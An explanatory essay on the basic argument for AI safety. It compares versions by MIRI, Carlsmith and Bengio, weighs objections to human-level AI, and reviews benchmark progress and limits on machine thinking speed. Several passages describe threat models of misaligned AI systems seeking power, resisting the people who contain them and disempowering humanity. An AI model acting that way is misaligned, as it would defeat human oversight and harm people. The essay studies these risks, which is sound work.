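# The basic argument for AI safety: capable systems are possible, valuable, and dangerous without reliable oversight

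## What the argument says and what it leaves out

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Some of the work concerns people who misuse AI, and some concerns ordinary accidents. The argument at the root of the field is about control: whether people could correct or stop a machine that thinks as well as they do and a good deal faster. Versions of it go back to the early 1950s, when no machine existed that it could apply to. In its shortest form it has three premises and a recommendation:

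1. Machines that reason as well as skilled people, and much faster, are possible.
2. Such machines would be worth a great deal to whoever builds or uses them.
3. If someone releases such machines to act independently while nobody has a known method of controlling them, they are hazardous.

Therefore, reliable control should come before release.

The possibility premise (1) is that capable systems can exist, and the value premise (2) gives somebody a motive to build them. The hazard premise (3) is that these systems would be dangerous if somebody ran them without reliable oversight, which leaves open whether anybody will.

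### The terms

Human-level reasoning means solving the range of problems that skilled people solve by thinking, about as well as they do. A correct proof counts even if nothing inside the system that found it resembles a mathematician's train of thought. "Much faster" refers to a speed-up factor, the number of hours of skilled human thinking that a system does in one hour of clock time. A system that does an analyst's forty-hour week of work in an hour has a factor of 40.

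Most of the systems people now have in mind contain a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next fragment is to follow. It writes by picking a fragment, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

A model learns to do this well through training, which differs from ordinary programming. As *AI risk intro 1* explains, a programmer who wants a computer to play chess has to break the goal down into simpler and simpler steps until only mechanical instructions remain. In training, an algorithm compares a network's output with an example or a score, slightly shifts the network's vast number of adjustable values in whatever direction would have improved the result, and repeats. Later rounds often use ratings from people, so that the model learns to produce answers that raters like. The developers choose the algorithm, the data and the scores,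 but not what the values end up computing, and mostly they cannot work that out by inspecting them afterwards. *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that has spent two decades on the subject, describes such systems as "grown".

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by choosing and taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. With a language model, this works as a loop in which the model writes a command, other software runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. An agent is an independent system when its actions take effect without a person approving each one. "Release" therefore includes a company letting an agent run unattended on its own internet-connected servers, as well as launching a product.

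Oversight means that people, or tools they have reason to trust, see and understand what a system does and can correct or stop it in time. A known method of control is a way to keep a system within its authorized limits, with evidence that it works for systems of that capability. Evidence from much weaker systems may not carry over. A hazard is a source of possible serious harm, however likely or unlikely that harm is. A tank of chlorine is a hazard even when it isn't leaking.

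### Where the steps need help

Even if the possibility and value premises are both true, it does not follow that anyone will build the machines. Concorde carried paying passengers at twice the speed of sound for 27 years, but no airline has offered supersonic flights since 2003. The argument also needs to assume that at least one party with the means and motive to build the machines will try, and that no cost, law or agreement will stop every such party.

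In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio claims that a dangerous autonomous system could be built, and acknowledges that this is weaker than claiming that one will be. He then describes how it might happen. Somebody might want to cause mass harm, an army might want agents for a cyberwar, or companies competing for market share might find that more autonomy makes for stronger products. *Keep The Future Human* applies the same reasoning to any given risk by asking whether advanced AI would make it possible, whether somebody would benefit from bringing it about, and whether existing institutions would prevent it. The question about institutions restates the bridging assumption, and answering "no" requires empirical evidence.

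Another gap in the argument is that building a system doesn't require letting it act independently. In principle, a developer could keep it sealed off. MIRI answers that a system buried deep underground with no network connection would be harmless and useless, and that people build AI because they want it to affect the world. That seems right about customers in general, but many arrangements fall between sealing a system off and letting it act without anyone's approval.

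The hazard premise is weak in a different way, because it is nearly trivial. Most people will grant that anything very capable that nobody can control could cause serious harm. They are more likely to disagree about the "if" clause, specifically whether today's methods already count as known methods of control and whether anyone would release such a system without them. Someone can accept all three premises and still see little to worry about if they think that today's methods do count and that nobody would release a system without them.

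Finally, showing that a system is hazardous does not show that it should not be built, or even that building it should wait. Societies run chemical plants and nuclear reactors, which are also hazardous. The recommendation to wait needs a further value judgment, partly empirical, that waiting for control would do less harm than not waiting might. I. J. Good, a British statistician whose 1965 paper is a founding text of the subject, shows how someone could reject that judgment. An article on Gizmodo draws attention to a sentence that people who quote the paper usually omit, in which Good wrote that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Anyone who believes that has a reason to hurry even if the machine is hazardous.

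The recommendation also assumes that control is achievable. If it is not, requiring control before release means never releasing the systems, which is a far larger demand.

### What the argument does not assume

The argument does not depend on when capable systems arrive. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote the most detailed version of the case while at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses 2070 as a horizon in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), but notes that the main arguments do not require the systems to arrive within any particular period. In MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015), Nate Soares likewise reported that researchers there tended to lack strong beliefs about timing. Ten years later, MIRI was uncomfortable ruling out their arrival within the next year or two. Timing does affect how urgent the recommendation is and how much researchers can learn from present systems about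 the dangerous ones.

The argument doesn't depend on machines being conscious. Soares used "intelligence" to mean problem-solving ability, so consciousness would matter only if engineers couldn't build machines that solve problems without it. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* warns against confusing intelligence with consciousness, and against imagining a machine that one day becomes conscious and wants power as a human might.

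For a related reason, the danger does not require malice. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) argues that artificial agents do not share humanity's evolutionary history, so there is no reason to expect them to lust for power or feel compassion. It does expect them to have instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help with many other goals. More resources, for example, help with nearly any goal. A chess program captures pieces because captures help it win, not because it hates them. Malicious people could make matters worse, as in Bengio's scenario, but the hazard premise holds without them.

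The argument does not require runaway self-improvement, though many readers know it in a form where AI designs better and better AI until it far surpasses people. Such self-improvement would shorten the time available for correcting mistakes, but Carlsmith puts less weight on it than earlier writers did and does not regard a sudden takeoff as essential. If machines reached human level and stayed near it for several years, independent systems without reliable control would still be hazardous, though people would have more chances to learn from smaller failures.

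The argument also covers serious harms short of extinction, such as a system emptying bank accounts or shutting down a power grid. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats extinction as needing a separate analysis from technological accidents. Carlsmith's version of the argument includes a stage at which AI systems have collectively caused more than a trillion dollars of damage, and it takes two more premises to get from there to an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

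### Where it comes from

The idea that machines could become dangerous appeared first in fiction. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale AI risks, traces it to Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920. The computing pioneer Alan Turing took it up in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio discussion program *The '51 Society*. Most of the talk is about whether intelligent machines are possible. Turing proposed a fairly simple machine that learns from experience under a schoolmaster, who has one key to signal pleasure and another to signal pain. He waited until the last paragraph to assume "for the sake of argument" that such machines could exist and ask what would follow. He thought they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so we should expect them to take control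 at some stage.

Turing covered the possibility and the danger of capable machines but gave hardly any motive for building them. The social force he discussed was opposition from intellectuals afraid for their jobs. Good (1965) supplied the motive in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, and since designing machines is one of those activities, he foresaw an "intelligence explosion". The machine would be the last invention people ever need make, he wrote, provided that it is "docile enough" to explain to its makers how they can control it. This passage, from a section with "value" in its title, contains all three premises in a few lines, though the danger appears only in the condition about docility. Norbert Wiener had published a warning about the purpose people put into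 a machine in 1960.

### The longer versions

Later writers added premises, mostly to explain why the harm would happen and how large it would be. The table compares four of these versions. Carlsmith's "APS systems" have advanced capability (they beat the best humans at some tasks that give power, such as science, strategy or persuasion), agentic planning (they make and carry out plans using models of the world) and strategic awareness (those models are reasonably accurate about what gaining power over people would bring). MIRI's "ASI" is artificial superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities.

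| Step | MIRI, *Four Background Claims* (2015) | Carlsmith (2021) | Bengio (2023) | MIRI, *The Problem* (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Claim 1: humans have a general problem-solving ability. Claim 2: AI could become much more intelligent than humans | Premise 1: APS systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | Hypothesis 1: human-level intelligence is possible, because brains are biological machines. Hypothesis 2: computers that learn as well as humans would generally surpass them | Point 1: there is no ceiling at human level |
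| Motive | No separate claim | Premise 2: strong incentives exist to build and deploy them | No separate claim; competition and malicious users appear in the discussion | No separate point; usefulness appears under point 2 |
| Pursuit of goals | No separate claim | Part of premise 1 | Claim 1: an autonomous, goal-directed superintelligence could exist | Point 2: ASI is very likely to exhibit goal-oriented behavior |
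| Wrong goals | Claim 4: highly intelligent AI will not be beneficial by default | Premise 3: avoiding unintended power-seeking is much harder than building systems that merely look attractive to deploy. Premise 4: some deployed systems seek power, with high impact | Claim 2: such a system is potentially rogue unless its goals strictly include the well-being of humanity and the biosphere. Claim 3: a potentially rogue system could exist as soon as people know the principles of superintelligence | Point 3: ASI is very likely to pursue the wrong goals |
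| Scale | Claim 3: the decisions of such systems will shape the future | Premise 5: the power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. Premise 6: this is an existential catastrophe | Definition 1: a potentially rogue AI could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humans | Point 4: ASI with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous |
| What to do | More work on AI safety | Outside its scope | Heavy investment in research and policy | Point 5: an aggressive policy response, including a halt |

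The short argument keeps the rows on possibility and motive and compresses everything about goals and scale into the word "hazardous". *Meta on the simplest case for AI catastrophe* (2026) argues that introductions to the subject overcomplicate it with insider jargon and running disputes between authors. Brevity also has a logical advantage, since a shorter argument has fewer premises that could be false. Carlsmith states each premise as conditional on the ones before it, so the probability of his conclusion is a product of six factors, P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) and so on, and each added premise can only lower it or leave it unchanged. *The Basic Case For Doom* illustrates this with four steps at 50 percent each, which give a probability of one in sixteen. But the short argument gives no probability for its conclusion, whereas Carlsmith estimated about 5 percent by 2070, later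 revised to above 10 percent.

By dropping the premise that these systems pursue goals, the short argument mainly loses an account of how the harm comes about. Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. A system is misaligned when what it in fact pursues differs from what its developers or users intended. If such a system also has strategic awareness, it might work against the people trying to contain it. Nothing in the short argument distinguishes that situation from a badly run factory.

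Critics find the claim about goal-directedness the weakest part of the argument. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that "goal-directed" covers very different things. A perfect maximizer, which always does whatever best serves one fixed measure of success, has a reason to seize every resource it can. A system that merely behaves like someone trying to make Walmart profitable may plan and forecast constantly without any tendency to take over the world. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that existing work already addresses the gaps she identifies, or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. They may be right, but if that much depends on the wording, there is some reason to prefer a version that holds for both kinds of system. The Walmart system could still do serious harm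 if nobody were able to correct it.

Leaving out the claim that control is difficult probably weakens the argument more. If control were easy, developers would have it well before release and would already be following the recommendation. Carlsmith's premise 3 and MIRI's point 3 are meant to rule this out. Without a premise like these, the argument provides no basis for judging how worried to be or how much to spend. Grace's criticism is also relevant here, because some difference between a machine's values and human ones may be harmless, and nobody knows how close they need to be. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, therefore calls the success of the longer argument a quantitative question rather than an analytical one.

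Without the premises about scale, the argument cannot be used to rank AI against other dangers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs a skeptical position on which AI threatens humanity's existence only through human frailty. The skeptic adds that there are good independent reasons to reduce that frailty, so there is little need to spend much on AI takeover scenarios. A defender who has only the short argument can insist on control before release, but cannot show that takeover deserves its own budget.

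An even shorter argument, Lovre's *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger*, has two premises: AI will probably change life on Earth very rapidly, and rapid change is hard to steer when many powerful parties want different things. It doesn't require independent machines, and it concludes only that a very bad outcome is possible. Both this argument and the three-premise one emphasize pace. None of the four versions in the table makes pace a numbered premise, though all of them mention the advantages of computer hardware or the speed of machine thought. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* argues that people ordinarily stay safe by noticing a problem while it is small, responding, and adjusting course. If events move too fast for that, people can lose control of them even where no machine is seeking power.

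## Whether a machine can reason as well as a person

The possibility premise covers both how well and how fast machines could reason. The claim that a machine can reason as well as a person, speed aside, might mean that no law of physics rules out such a machine. It might also mean that no theorem about computation rules one out, in which case a computer with the right program would be enough. Many people instead take it as a prediction that present methods, chiefly training large language models, will produce one.

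The basic argument depends on the claims about physics and computation but not on the forecast, and some people accept those claims without accepting the forecast. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defended the possibility of human-level AI while holding that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half. The forecast affects how urgent the problem is, because the machines could be a few years away if present methods are enough, but nobody can say how long they will take if they depend on a new idea.

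### From brains to programs

A human brain is about 1.4 kilograms of matter running on roughly 20 watts, and some brains prove theorems. Physics therefore permits at least one arrangement of matter that reasons at human level. It remains to show that people could make another by some route other than having children. Chalmers offers an emulation argument for this, with three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
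2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI (meaning AI of at least human level).

He concludes that such AI will exist within centuries unless something prevents it, such as a disaster or a decision not to build it.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Every other organ seems to fit that description, and biologists have found no sign that the brain is an exception. The second premise, that people will emulate the brain, assumes that a computer can simulate physical processes to any level of detail needed. This is the weakest of the three premises as a prediction, and Chalmers's sense was that most neuroscientists found the popular dates for brain emulation too optimistic. But the possibility premise doesn't specify a date, so it needs only the weaker claim that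 people could in principle emulate the brain. The third premise is close to true by definition, because an emulation has to reproduce a person's approximate patterns of behavior, including how they solve problems.

Someone can still reject the first premise by holding that a nonphysical mind steers the brain in a way no machine could imitate. Chalmers is sympathetic to some kinds of dualism, the view that consciousness is not physical, but he finds little evidence for the strong kind that this objection requires. He does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

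Chalmers also argues that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. This argument is weaker than it looks, because evolution may have needed enormous luck, and we would be here to observe its success however unlikely it was.

In 1936 Turing described a universal machine, which can do the work of any other computing machine when given a description of it. Ordinary computers are universal in this sense, apart from their limited memory. In a 1985 paper, the physicist David Deutsch extended the idea to physical objects, arguing that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system. His 2012 essay *Creative Blocks* applied this to AI, arguing that because a brain is a finite physical system, some program on a general-purpose computer would do whatever a brain does, given enough time and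 memory.

Deutsch's principle depends on the laws of physics, so a new discovery could overturn it. It also leaves open how long the program would take to run and how anyone would find it. Deutsch thought that researchers had made no progress toward general intelligence in six decades, and that they first needed a better philosophical account of creativity.

### Matching a brain without copying it

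In this argument, an emulated brain proves that a suitable program exists, but developers don't have to build AI that way. The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport distinguishes simulation from emulation in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). One system simulates another if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs, and emulates it if it also goes through the same steps in between. For example, two programs can sort the same list of names alphabetically using quite different procedures, and for most purposes it doesn't matter which one is used.

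Human-level reasoning, as defined earlier, requires only a loose simulation, which doesn't have to match any particular person's outputs. Rapaport credits his colleague Stuart Shapiro with observing that human ability covers a range and that a machine only has to fall somewhere within it.

A different worry is that a machine might produce all the right outputs without understanding anything. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room and following a rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to return for the ones he receives. People outside take him for a fluent speaker, but he understands none of the conversation. Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up each reply in an impossibly large table. Chalmers thinks these objections fail, but for this purpose he sets them aside, as Soares does, by judging intelligence on behavior alone.

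People judge one another in much the same way. Daily Nous, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, summarizes an article arguing that we infer a colleague's understanding from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. According to the same article, a pocket calculator clearly lacks general intelligence despite being superhuman at arithmetic, so a behavioral standard has to cover a wide range of problems. Block's table suggests that the standard should also include new problems, because a system could pass a familiar test from memory.

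### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose deny that any program can reason as well as a person. Their argument starts from a theorem about formal systems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. Gödel showed that for any such system that is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its negation) and can express basic arithmetic, one can construct a sentence G about numbers that is true exactly when the system cannot prove G. If the system proved G, G would be false, and a system that includes ordinary arithmetic would then contradict itself. So a consistent system cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.

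Lucas (1961) applied this to minds. Suppose someone claims that a machine matches a human mathematician. The statements the machine can prove are the theorems of some formal system, and that system has its own sentence G. The machine cannot prove G, but the mathematician can see that G is true, so the two are not equivalent. The same reasoning applies to any other machine.

The mathematician can prove only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To see that G itself is true, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. This is easy for a toy system, but nobody has any obvious way of knowing it for a system complex enough to reproduce everything a mathematician can do. Mathematicians also make mistakes and retract them, and a machine that did the same would not be a consistent formal system. Turing had already made this point in 1947,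 when he observed that such theorems set no limit on machines that aren't claimed to be infallible.

Penrose developed the argument further and concluded that brains exploit quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers points out that Penrose still regards the brain as a mechanical system, so even if he is right, engineers might build a device that exploits the same processes. Penrose's conclusion would then refute the claim about computation but not the claim about physics. Chalmers gives a similar answer to Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, who argued that brains do not work by following explicit symbolic rules. Machines don't have to work that way either, and neural networks are an example of machines that don't.

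Whether or not the Gödel objection holds, it makes little practical difference. A machine that matched people at chemistry, law and strategy, and fell short only on its own Gödel sentence, would still have human-level reasoning for the purposes of the basic argument.

### Systems too complex to model

Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics but deny that anyone could write software to match it. They argue that engineering human-level intelligence would require emulating the human neurocognitive system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behavior. In their view, no such model is possible for a complex system such as the brain. They compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine, and they conclude that the general intelligence of crows can't be engineered either.

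A complex system, in the technical sense used here, is one whose behavior depends on more than its last step or two and which can't be described by averages over time and space without losing information. Turbulent flow is one of the simplest examples.

Rapaport replies that the argument uses "cannot" in two senses. Landgrebe and Smith give evidence that no known mathematics can model such systems, but their conclusion requires that no possible mathematics could. Computer science has results of that strength. Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that a program could tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, which proved that no such program can exist. Landgrebe and Smith derive no such contradiction. They say the necessary advance would be more far-reaching than the invention of calculus, and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having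 thought it would never come. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

He also objects that they demand a perfect model when a rough one might do, since people get by on rough models too. This is not quite fair. Their definition of artificial general intelligence requires only that a machine cope with the world about as well as people do, and they could reply that mathematics offers no usable model of the brain, even a rough one.

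But it isn't clear why engineers would need a predictive model of the brain. A weather simulation soon diverges from the real weather because small errors grow, but it keeps producing plausible weather. Similarly, an emulation of a particular person would soon stop predicting what that person does, but it might still behave like a sensible person, which is all it needs to do. Rapaport notes that engineers built steam engines, which Landgrebe and Smith count as complex systems, without fully analyzing them mathematically. He compares their argument to claiming that the only way to the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

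Language models are an awkward case for Landgrebe and Smith, because developers trained them without any mathematical theory of conversation. The 2023 edition of their book argued that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network whose replies would suit any conversation as a whole. Rapaport wrote that same year that ChatGPT arguably already produced such replies, though he thought it understood none of them. Landgrebe and Smith kept their core argument in the second edition (2025).

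### Whether learning could find the program

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to give the kind of formal proof that Rapaport asked for. They consider it useful to treat human thought as computation, but claim that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. They infer that any system built in the near future is at best a "decoy".

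A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows extremely fast with the size of the input. If the time grows with the square of the size, doubling the input quadruples the work, which is tolerable. If the time doubles with every added bit, an input of 300 bits takes more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. Such problems are solvable in principle, but no improvement in hardware makes large cases practical.

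Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a source of data. Each example pairs a situation *s* with what a person did in it. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed length, that satisfies

P(*A*(*s*) is acceptable) ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviors, *B*ₛ is the set of behaviors acceptable in situation *s*, and *n* is the size of the input. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(*n*) is a margin that may shrink as *n* grows, though not too fast. If 10 of 1,000 possible replies are acceptable, the program has to be right slightly more than 1 percent of the time. An engineer who can't meet this very low standard can't build human-level AI.

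To show that Dr. Ingenia can't, van Rooij and colleagues connect her task to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem computer scientists already knew to be intractable. In Perfect-vs-Chance, someone receives strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1. Either some short program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to tell which. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on these strings and conclude that a perfect program exists if the method beat chance, and that none exists if it didn't. She would then have a fast solution to a problem that has none, so her learning method cannot exist.

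Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the error to the proof's assumption about data. The proof works only if the learning method can handle *any* data that a reasonably fast program could generate, but Dr. Ingenia's method only needs to handle human behavior, which is one particular source of data with a great deal of structure. If the examples are chess moves, for instance, they follow the rules of chess. The sources that defeat every learner include cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that a learner can infer nothing useful about the rule from examples. Nobody has shown that human behavior resembles those sources.

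The theorem van Rooij and colleagues present is sound if "the data" means any data at all, but it then amounts to Leslie Valiant's 1984 finding that some easily computed rules are impossible to learn from examples. They have not proved the theorem for data on human behavior.

Guerzhoy supports this by applying the proof to image classification. The proof doesn't depend on the examples being human behavior, so one could replace them with the photographs and labels of ImageNet, a well-known image collection, and "prove" that no machine can learn to classify those. Machines have done so since 2012. The same proof would also "show" that no machine can learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

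A defender might try to repair the proof by arguing that when people run complicated algorithms by hand, for example to encrypt a message, their behavior could be unlearnable. Guerzhoy replies that people usually do such work on paper, and that the task may become much easier to learn if the data include the intermediate steps. Leaving out the steps or the secret key makes learning impossible for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. A repaired proof would also have to allow for inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to find some patterns more readily than others. For example, the networks that first succeeded on ImageNet had a design that suited natural images.

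Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human-level reasoning unlearnable, not that it can be learned. Whether it can is therefore an empirical question, and developers have been testing it at great expense.

### How far present methods have come

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). He thinks machines can reach it by other means. He has long argued that text contains too little about how the physical world behaves, and that learning to predict words does not teach a system to predict the results of its own actions.

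ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to that second ability. An AI system plays small, unfamiliar games without instructions, and has to work out by playing what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them. In *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that no frontier model reached 1 percent. That looked like good evidence for LeCun, but by late July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored about 30 percent, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026).

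In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation published two scores for the model, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. They differ because each test used a different harness, the software around a model that passes it observations, carries out its moves and manages what stays in its working text. The lower score came from a standard harness that treats all developers' models alike, and the higher one from a harness using memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. The lower score is the right one for comparing models, but the higher one also counts as evidence of what a machine can do, because it is fair to test a system with its own software, just as it is fair to let a person use a notebook. Even a perfect score would leave much of reasoning untested, because the games are small and closed, and each has a definite way to win. The foundation does not claim that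 Astra has general intelligence.

FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research organization Epoch AI, consists of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), put the best score at the July 2025 launch at about 5 percent and GPT-6 Astra's at 97.6 percent. The two scores come from slightly different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, after a review that fixed errors in 42 percent of the problems across all of FrontierMath's tiers. Corrections on that scale make the early scores hard to interpret, but they can't plausibly account for most of the rise. The test leaves out the mathematical work that comes before there is a problem with a checkable answer, such as deciding which question is worth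 asking.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how often a model succeeds at tasks of each length. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated this horizon at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. By May the estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

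A 16-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, not that it works unattended for that long. If a job consisted of five such tasks in a row, and the failures were independent, the model would finish it about 3 percent of the time. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, whereas much skilled work involves figuring out what somebody wants or noticing that a plan no longer makes sense.

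LeCun can fairly reply that none of these tests has much to do with the physical world. He can add that the systems taking them are no longer pure predictors of text, since developers also train them by rewarding successful attempts at tasks and then connect them to other software. But then his claim that "language models are not a viable path" applies only to pure text predictors, and not to the systems companies are building. It is still unclear whether those systems' skill at tasks a computer can score carries over to tasks where even experts need months to judge the work.

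## How much faster than a person a machine could think

The possibility premise also includes the claim that a machine could think much faster than a person, and "faster" can mean four things. Each elementary step might take less time, just as a transistor switches faster than a neuron fires. The machine might do more reasoning per second, which can happen even with slow steps if it needs fewer of them. It might work longer hours, because it doesn't sleep. Or its owner might run many copies of it at once.

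Only quicker steps and higher output make a single train of thought faster. A surgeon who needs an answer within a minute gains nothing from a system that also works nights, and probably little from a thousand copies of a slow one, but a company with 20,000 contracts to check would benefit from the copies.

### What physics allows

Few neurons fire more than a few hundred times a second, even in bursts. Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, puts the brain's "clock rate" at about 100 cycles a second. The chips in AI data centers run at one to two billion cycles a second, ten to twenty million times as fast.

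Signals also travel faster in machines. Nerve fibers carry them at speeds from about one meter a second in the thinnest fibers to about 120 in the fastest, so a signal needs at least a millisecond to cross a brain. Light in an optical fiber travels at 200,000 kilometers a second and crosses a 100-meter building in half a microsecond. A machine can therefore be far larger than a brain without signals taking longer to travel between its parts.

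Energy also limits computation. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a 20-watt brain could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Landauer's limit restricts how much thinking a given power supply can support, but not how quickly one thought can follow another.

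People disagree about how close the brain comes to this limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in 2021 that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the limit allows, because neurons must pump thousands of ions across their membranes before they can fire again. Cannell replies that a synapse, the junction between two neurons, does something closer to multiplying than to flipping a switch, and that multiplying takes far more energy. He adds that chipmakers can't shrink their circuits much further, and that the brain is still more efficient than their chips.

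If Cannell is right, conventional hardware will not do vastly more thinking per watt than people, but it can use more watts. Readers replied that a machine could be the size of a factory, and one pointed out that a jet is faster than a bird even though the bird may use less energy per mile. Bengio estimates that a 10,000-chip training cluster uses about a million watts, enough to power 50,000 human brains.

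### How much computing matches a brain

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, tried to estimate the computing power that would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software. His unit is the FLOP/s, one arithmetic operation per second on numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods:

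- modeling the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do
- taking a part whose function machines can already approximate, such as the retina, and scaling up to the whole brain
- using the brain's energy budget and Landauer's limit to find an upper bound
- using the rate at which parts of the brain communicate, which he discussed only briefly

Carlsmith gave most weight to modeling the mechanisms, and on that basis considered 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s a plausible range. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ at less than 10 percent. He also warned that the science is far from settled. For example, biologists have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but as of his report nobody had built a simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

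An estimate like this implies how fast a given computer could think. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, can do about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Fugaku could in principle run 400 minds at human speed, or one mind at up to 400 times human speed. If it takes 10¹⁷, the factor is 4, and if it takes 10¹³, the factor is 40,000. At 10²¹, Fugaku would need about 40 minutes for each second of human thought. The brain's computing requirements are too uncertain for hardware figures alone to settle how fast a machine would think.

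They do suggest that raw arithmetic is no longer the main obstacle. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, does about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second on roughly 700 watts. But Carlsmith stresses that a computer also has to store information and move it fast enough. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all the connections in his brain simulation. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every step.

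### Why fast parts don't make an equally fast thinker

A brain makes up for its slow neurons by using about 86 billion of them at once, with at least a hundred trillion synapses between them. An H100 chip does only a few hundred thousand multiplications per clock cycle, so it has to do in sequence what a brain does in parallel, which cancels much of the advantage of its faster parts.

Fetching data from memory reduces the machine's speed advantage further. Suppose a language model needs 50 billion of its adjustable values to compute each token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. If each value takes up one byte, the chip has to fetch 50 billion bytes from memory per token. An H100 can fetch a little over three trillion bytes a second, so each token takes about 15 milliseconds, which limits output to fewer than 70 tokens a second. The chip's clock ticks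 more than 20 million times per token. Cannell estimates that chips of this type can do hundreds or thousands of times more arithmetic per second than their memory can supply data for.

Developers can speed up a model by dividing it among several chips, which then fetch different parts of it at the same time. But the chips have to exchange results at every layer of the network, and the model cannot start on the next token until it has chosen the current one. It is much easier to use the spare arithmetic to run copies for more people than to make one copy think faster. Once a chip has fetched the values, it can apply them to dozens of separate conversations, which multiplies its total output without making any one conversation faster.

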